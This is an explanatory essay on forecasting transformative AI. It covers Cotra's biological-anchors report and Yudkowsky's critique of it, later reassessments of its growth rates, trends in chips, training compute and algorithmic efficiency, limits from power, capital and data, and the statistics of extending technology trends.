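Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most elaborate version of the method in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" is transformative AI). Where Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much computing power it takes to *run* a mind, Cotra asked how much it takes to *train* one and when a project could afford that much. This suits modern AI better, because training a model takes far more computing power than each use of it.

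Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists six "anchors" in its visual summary of the report. Each is a different estimate of how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. Cotra converted each anchor into the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and gave it a weight.

| Anchor | Median operations needed | Weight | Year by the simple formula |
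|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: the brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2033 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2043 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2046 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2049 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2056 |
| Evolution: all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2066 |

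The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six are far too low. (The last column is not Cotra's. It applies the formula to the trends described below, starting from the 10²³ operations that went into GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.)

The evolution anchor shows how rough these quantities are. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a low weight because it seemed to require too little computation. Human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and the anchor would have given existing AI models at the time a substantial chance of being transformative.

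Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. They start from a model that does as much computation as a brain while handling the same amount of information. For language, one second of human experience is three or four words of reading. Cotra estimated how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, such a model would have, and used measured scaling laws to work out how many training examples it would need. The length of each example depends on the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. That takes about a second if the model can learn from predicting the next word, but could take months if it has to learn from how a long project turned out. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from there to about 12 days, and the long one from there to about 32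 years. She considered the length of the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

To find out when a project could afford the training, Cotra combined three trends:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- After a rapid rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

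If the doubling time for algorithms is 2.5 years, these trends add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. People usually call the combined quantity "effective compute", the amount of computation a project can afford, adjusted for better algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor is about 38 doublings above GPT-3, which at this rate would take about 29 years from 2020. Cotra's full model used probability distributions for the amount of computation needed, and included the early rise and the ceilings. It gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose 2050 as a round figure for the median.

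The anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but the formula turns this into a spread of only 33 years. The spread would be wider with the ceilings included, because they would push the later dates back, in some cases beyond 2100. The central date still changes little across a wide range of assumptions about brains, but it is much more sensitive to errors in the three trends.

### The case against using the brain

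Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known attack on the report. He wrote it as a dialogue, with invented lines for Moravec and Open Philanthropy, and argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. They know almost nothing about the third, and they can't get a date from the other two without it.

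He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky thinks biology can't fill the gap because brains and computers use their resources differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks it is just as wrong to reason from the brain's computation. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of operations in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions a second, one after another, and may need far fewer in total.

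The analogy is a fair warning against borrowing numbers from biology, but it is slightly overstated. Researchers have found that AI models improve predictably as training compute increases, and there is no such relationship for watts, so computation is a sensible quantity to track. This still doesn't show that the brain's level of computation is the right threshold.

Yudkowsky also thought that an estimate assuming the methods of 2020 would usually be too high, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for more efficient methods. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky considered her allowance absurdly small. It implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers could have matched any result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power, but in 2006 they were only just learning to train networks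 more than a few layers deep.

One reply is that Cotra asked when a project could afford to build transformative AI by brute force, which is a narrower question than when it will arrive. Epoch AI suggests treating her answer as a "soft upper bound", since someone may find a cheaper way first. For this reason, Cotra thought her model gave too low a probability of arrival by later dates. She also thought it gave too high a probability of arrival by early dates, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles might intervene. But most readers remembered her median date, which is not an upper bound.

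Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. He cited a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put AI thirty years away, which a 2020 report with a median of 2050 fits exactly. He hinted that the rate of algorithmic progress was uncertain enough to be adjusted to give whatever date seemed reasonable. There is little evidence that Cotra did this. She took the rate mainly from one of the two systematic studies she knew of, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main input. When she announced the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to circulate the key charts in isolation.

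A reader who replied to the announcement compared the framework to a climate model. Someone who thinks that data, not computing power, is the bottleneck can raise the amount of computation required, replace the algorithm trend with one for data, and still use the rest. The framework is therefore useful for finding exactly where two people disagree, but it doesn't help the many readers who can't judge the inputs themselves.

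### The parameters that proved wrong

By 2026, a median of 2050 looked late to most people who follow AI closely, and Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, went back over the report to find out why. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed it in 2022, relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox had checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data. (Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.)

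Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became about 200% more efficient each year instead of the expected 30%. Companies also lengthened their training runs, which neither model included.

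Alexander puts AGI about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, beyond GPT-3. Counting from 2020, the formula gives a wait of 22 years (2042) if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years (2032) if it is 10.7-fold. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 2033. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came from a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months, or efficiency improved by 68% a year. Cotra slowed this to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can't yet aim directly at a transformative model, which nobody has built, the way they can at a simple image test.

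Her adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it accounts for only about 30% of the error in this parameter. The rest was already in the study. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image model had become an easy one, with few improvements left to find. (The 200% figure is also an estimate, and could be biased if the best algorithms tend to go into the largest training runs.)

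Several critics had noticed this danger earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two trends. He worried mainly about hardware, but also noticed that the algorithm forecast depended on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and objected that she had used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Since an error in a growth rate multiplies the whole predicted wait, leaving out that uncertainty made the range of dates too narrow. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

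Alexander thinks the report holds up fairly well. Progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced the approach Cotra extrapolated. He credits Yudkowsky with getting the direction of the error right, since Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 one way or another. But Yudkowsky deserves more credit than that, because the input that proved wrong was the growth of knowledge, which he had singled out as the hard one to plot. At the rate Epoch AI measured, 15 years of better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 14 million, not 50.

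The reassessment checked the growth rates but could not check the threshold, because nobody has yet built the AI in question. Alexander writes that the anchors fit his sense of how far AI has come and how far it still has to go, which is weak evidence. He also thinks a horizon of a few seconds is clearly too short and one of years is probably too long, since people divide most long projects into shorter tasks. He argues that this hardly changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. At 10.7-fold annual growth, an error of one order of magnitude in the threshold moves the date by only about a year, but an error of six orders would move it by about six years.

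David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose point Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, noticed another problem with the threshold. Cotra assumed that AI is about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, because they have almost nothing to do with the state of algorithms. Yet Cotra counted algorithmic progress from 2020. If she had started in 2000, two decades of halvings would have reduced the computation needed in 2020 by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, which brings the date forward by about five to eight years at her growth rates.

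A newer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its threshold on METR's time horizons rather than on the brain. It uses them to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. The group's forecasters can test the growth of time horizons every few months, but they still have to guess how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

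## Has computing kept growing exponentially?

The claim that computing grows exponentially can refer to any of four measures. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip. Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find a way to get the same result with less computation, which can happen without better chips.

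All four measures in the table have grown exponentially, but at very different rates. The figures for price-performance and training compute come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the figure for algorithms from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The transistor figure compares Intel's first microprocessor, which had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, with Nvidia's Blackwell, a 2024 AI chip with 208 billion.

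| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2024 | 1.4× | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Price-performance of AI chips | since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 33,000-fold |
| Training compute of the largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 10 million-fold |

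A forecast that assumed training compute grows at the pace of Moore's law would be too low by a factor of about 300,000 after ten years.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, from about 60 components to 65,000. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, and the industry has stayed close to that pace ever since. Going from 2,300 transistors to 208 billion takes about 26 doublings, which happened in 53 years. (Blackwell is really two chips joined together, but counting only one of them removes just one doubling.)

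Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink both its dimensions and its voltage by a factor k:

1. C falls by a factor of k, and V² by k².
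2. The smaller transistor can switch k times as often, so f rises by k.
3. The power per transistor therefore falls by k².
4. Its area also falls by k², so each square millimetre of the chip gives off the same heat as before.

With k at about 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, for the same power.

This stopped working because transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage rises steeply as designers lower the voltage at which the transistors switch. Engineers could not run chips at much below one volt, so chips with more and faster transistors would have overheated. By then, clock speeds had risen more than a thousandfold from the early 1970s, to over 3 billion cycles a second. They have only about doubled in the two decades since.

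Designers instead used the extra transistors to do more things at once. They put several processors on one chip, and graphics chips came to have thousands of simple ones. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among many processors, so AI lost less from the end of Dennard scaling than most software did. Designers also began to use less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. But designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

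The other replacement for Dennard scaling was more electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. It expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Chips are still becoming more efficient, but more slowly. With a new generation every two years, Dennard's rule would raise the number of operations per unit of energy by about 68% a year. Epoch AI measured a rise of 28% a year for AI chips between 2010 and 2024.

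### What $1,000 buys

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of computing's price-performance, going back to when clerks did sums by hand. *The Progress of Computing* (2001) found that fast exponential growth began around the Second World War. Computing power per dollar improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the war, which is a doubling about every 30 years. From 1940 to 2001 it grew by an average of 55% a year, doubling about every 19 months. Kurzweil's estimate for the start of the twentieth century was much faster than Nordhaus's, with a doubling every three years.

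Growth has continued since, though probably at a slower rate. The 49% a year in the table covers only about three years, and growth was uneven within them. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI used a rate of 35% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years, in a study of how long training runs can last. The doubling time has risen, whereas Kurzweil expected it to fall below one year.

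As a result, $1,000 bought only about 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2023, a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ he had forecast. Three more years of growth at 49% would bring that to about 3 × 10¹⁴ in late 2026. Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, provides a rough check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its 200,000 chips and other hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. If each chip is as fast as an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, $1,000 bought about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second in March 2025 and should buy about 10¹⁴ now.

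So $1,000 still buys 30 to 100 times less computing than Kurzweil expected for 2023. If that amount grows 49% a year, it will reach 10¹⁶ operations a second between about 2035 and 2038. Kurzweil expected 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s and used that figure to date the singularity, but at this rate $1,000 will not buy that much until the 2090s. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as the most likely range for 2045, but it assumes that growth will slow sharply. At the current rate, the figure for 2045 would be between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸.

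### Why training compute has grown so much faster

Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI divided the growth since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. (The factors multiply to about 3.6, slightly less than the measured total of 4.2, because some models lack data for one or more of them.)

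The split is more lopsided in terms of money. Epoch AI's latest figures show training compute growing fivefold a year and the cost of training growing 3.5-fold, so computing per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth. Spending growth also seems to have sped up, since *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put it at 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

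Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to this growth. If a run takes too long, a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will finish with a better model. For this reason, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Companies could use more chips instead, but they would have to spend even more.

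It isn't clear that the fivefold trend has held since mid-2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that it performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. GPT-5 also used less than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10²⁷. Companies may well have reached this without disclosing it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

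### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the four quantities to measure. The halving time of eight months comes from a statistical comparison of 231 language models, and Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) fell five- to tenfold a year. When they restricted the comparison to open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining improvement was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares these two results with a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and remarks that all three agree well.

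Estimates in the wider literature are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that mostly point to a several-fold improvement each year, but their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. One problem is that the statistical methods often wrongly assume that every company has equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Correcting this could make the rate of progress in one published estimate up to nine times slower.

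Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Matching an existing model is easier than reaching a new level of ability, partly because developers can train a new model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. A rate that includes such copying is useful for predicting how fast other developers will catch up, but using it to forecast the most advanced models would predict their arrival too early.

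Some of the gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain from better algorithms of over 20,000-fold, most of it from this one change of design. But at 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

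The 20,000 figure is doubtful because it relies on a very long extrapolation, from small experiments to 10²³ operations. But if gains do grow with scale, part of the measured progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs, and that part would slow when the runs stop growing. A forecaster who multiplies the growth rates of computing and algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if computing stopped growing, would then be too optimistic.

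Better training data may be another large part of the explanation. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Companies can keep improving their data even if their budgets stop growing.

### When the spending has to stop

If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it will pass $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, in about ten and a half years. The $1 billion starting point is reasonable, since *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected that the largest runs would cost more than that by 2027.

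Companies rarely reveal what a single training run costs, but current figures are available for their total spending on computing, which includes serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that growth continued, annual spending would pass $100 trillion in under six years. Starting from the same level but growing threefold a year, as OpenAI's spending was, it would take about seven.

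Nobody will spend the world's whole output on computers, so growth in spending has to slow before it reaches that level. The exact ceiling makes little difference to when that happens, because if spending triples every year, it goes from 1% of world output to 100% in only about four years.

Price-performance could keep growing after that. If it kept rising by 49% a year while spending and the length of runs stayed flat, training compute would grow about 21,000-fold in 25 years. At today's rate of fivefold a year, the same growth takes just over six years. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that another six years' worth of scaling takes 20 to 25 years. The recent growth of training compute can therefore support forecasts of what AI will achieve in the next few years, but not by 2050.

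The largest companies can delay the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

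By then, keeping up fourfold growth would require worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. It would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029, or over 3% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, but it doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise. Even if investment stayed flat, companies would keep adding to their stock of chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could go on training new models.

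### Power, chips, capital and data

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as that of OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. It expected electric power to be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips, and then by training data and the time signals take to travel between chips. The projected run is 400 times as large as Grok 4's. At fivefold growth a year, companies would close that gap in early 2029, so the projection is still achievable if they have been making larger runs since Grok 4.

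The study's middle estimate of the power available to American AI data centres in 2030, about 30 gigawatts, now looks too low. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide and that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If this continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, not much less than the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025.

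The IEA expects much slower growth. In its central projection, all the world's data centres together use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts, up from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Electricity use by AI data centres triples over those five years, growing about 25% a year. If chips also become 28% more efficient each year, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year. If power doubled every year instead, compute would grow about 2.6-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI measures in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Data centres usually draw less than their rated power, so the two forecasts are somewhat closer than they look, but they still imply very different futures. The IEA thinks that equipment shortages and slow grid connections have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely.

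Ostrovsky thinks that American power supply will probably keep up. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for the power. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, and companies can train one model across several sites if no single site has enough power. The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year. If data centres partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. But shutting down part of a training run is technically difficult, and gas turbines are scarce. The IEA reports that orders for them rose 70% in 2025.

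Chips and memory were a tighter constraint in 2026. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, to last until at least the end of 2027. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Growth in newly sold computing power has also slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

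Production can still rise quickly. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, argues that a shortage of skilled workers will probably limit the world's AI chips to a total of 10³⁶ operations by 2034. That is two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4, so the limit would hardly constrain the next few models. But it would rule out reaching the most demanding of Cotra's biological anchors by that date, unless better algorithms reduce the computation required.

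New data centres are becoming too expensive for large technology companies to fund from their own cash. Nvidia's chief executive puts the price of one gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, and The Information reports that the investment required by 2030 could approach $7 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The pace of construction therefore depends increasingly on whether lenders and investors expect AI to pay off.

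So far investors have been willing to lend. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it since then. Broadcom and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without such a promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. This is good evidence that money won't be the limit at the scale of tens of billions. It is weaker evidence for trillions, particularly since the guarantors sell the chips, and a slump in AI would hurt them too.

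It is harder to predict when training data will become a limit. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words, and that by 2030 there would be enough data for training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that human-written text will run out around the end of the decade. Developers hope to replace it with AI-written text, or with training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

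Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, and it should have begun to level off if useful data were already running short. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the record as confirming that pretraining still has room to improve.

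The acceleration may be a temporary effect of catching up. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the new slope is weak evidence about the next few years. The unseen text was also OpenAI's own computer code, which is easier than most writing for AI systems to produce and check in large amounts, so good data may be scarcer in other fields.

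## How far ahead can a technology trend be extended?

Researchers can test the method behind a forecast for 2050 on old data, without waiting until 2050. Statisticians call this hindcasting. They extend a trend using only the data available in some past year, then compare the result with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this with the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years.

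The researchers tested six formulas for forecasting technology costs. One was a general form of Moore's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. It holds that the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

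The two laws perform similarly because production also usually grows exponentially. Suppose the total output of a product doubles every three years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, which fits both laws equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

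The laws give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate, which matters for AI because spending on chips can't keep growing as it has. If chip output levelled off, the total ever made would take longer and longer to double, so under Wright's law price-performance would improve more and more slowly instead of at a steady rate. Anyone who uses Wright's law therefore has to forecast production first. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, assumes that the payload sent into orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year. On that assumption, the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040.

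### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a Moore's-law forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so each year the logarithm changes by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock of typical size K, the technology's yearly volatility. The shocks accumulate because each year starts from where the last one ended.

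A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as the estimate of μ and extends it τ years ahead. There are two sources of error:

1. Future shocks add a variance (average squared error) of K² each year, or τK² in total.
2. The estimated slope is itself off, with a variance of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies that by τ², which gives τ²K²/m.

Adding the two and taking the square root gives:

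standard error = K√(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast 25 years ahead, the standard deviation of the error is about 10.7K with 7 years of data and 6.1K with 50 years, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for nearly four-fifths of the error variance with 7 years of data and a third with 50. Measuring more often within the same seven years doesn't improve the slope estimate, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last values.

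These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so dividing them by μ converts them to years. The table shows the results for five technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of μ and K. The last two columns give the approximate standard error in the date when a technology reaches the level forecast for 25 years ahead.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | Error with 7 years of data | Error with 50 years of data |
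|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 6 years | 3 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 9 years | 5 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 11 years | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 16 years | 9 years |

A transistor forecast that is off by five years gets the cost wrong by a factor of about 13. That is small compared with the 270,000-fold fall that the trend predicts over 25 years.

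Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile. For the fast ones, K is roughly three-quarters of μ. The series that measure AI ability begin in 2019 or later, so m is at most about 7. If AI ability behaves like the costs of those technologies, a 25-year forecast has a standard error of about eight years, whatever the growth rate. A level of ability forecast for 2051 would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of arriving between 2043 and 2059.

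That range is too narrow. With so few years of data, K is also uncertain, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.5 when m is 7. A good or bad year also tends to carry over into the next, which Farmer and Lafond found roughly doubles the squared error. Together, these corrections raise the standard error from eight years to about 14 and widen the range to 2037 to 2065. For a forecast three years ahead, the same method gives an error of less than three years.

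Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five latest yearly changes. Once they had allowed for the carry-over between years, the errors grew much as predicted as the forecasts reached further ahead. Beyond 11 years, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

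The sample was also somewhat favourable. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to leave out. The data are also all costs, in dollars per unit, whereas AI ability has no such natural unit. For these reasons, the 14 years are better read as a minimum.

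### Exponential curves and S-curves

A random walk with drift has no ceiling, but the physicist Theodore Modis thinks every real growth process does. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued against Kurzweil mainly on the grounds that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential.

When a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential curve that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 5% of the ceiling the gap is about 5%, much less than the typical yearly shock to transistor costs. At 13% the gap is 15%, which Modis considers the point where people can no longer confuse the two curves. At half the ceiling it is 100%.

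The data contain almost no information about a trend's ceiling until growth is close to it, and by then little time is left. Going from 13% of the ceiling to 50% takes fewer than three of the original doubling times. For a quantity that initially doubles every seven months, that is about a year and a half.

Modis tried to estimate the remaining growth with a rule of thumb. He argued that a growing thing has no serious effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size. In his examples, serious effects began at 7% to 13% of final size. If information technology was already transforming society, it could therefore grow at most about 14-fold more.

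His forecasts on this basis were too low. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the 2020s. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, which puts his limit near 25 billion. Each of the two chips in Nvidia's Blackwell has about 104 billion. In 2005 he put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the European Union. More than 90% of people in both places are now online.

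Kurzweil answered the general objection by arguing that new methods take over from exhausted ones. In an exchange on the website Edge, he described the long exponential as a cascade of S-curves. He did not think this happens automatically, and in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) he accepted that a forecaster may extend a trend only if new methods are available to continue it.

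One of Modis's own examples supports Kurzweil here. Cumulative American oil production looked exponential until about 1951 and then closely followed a logistic curve, so by the 2000s it seemed to be approaching its ceiling. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale by fracking, and annual production rose to new records.

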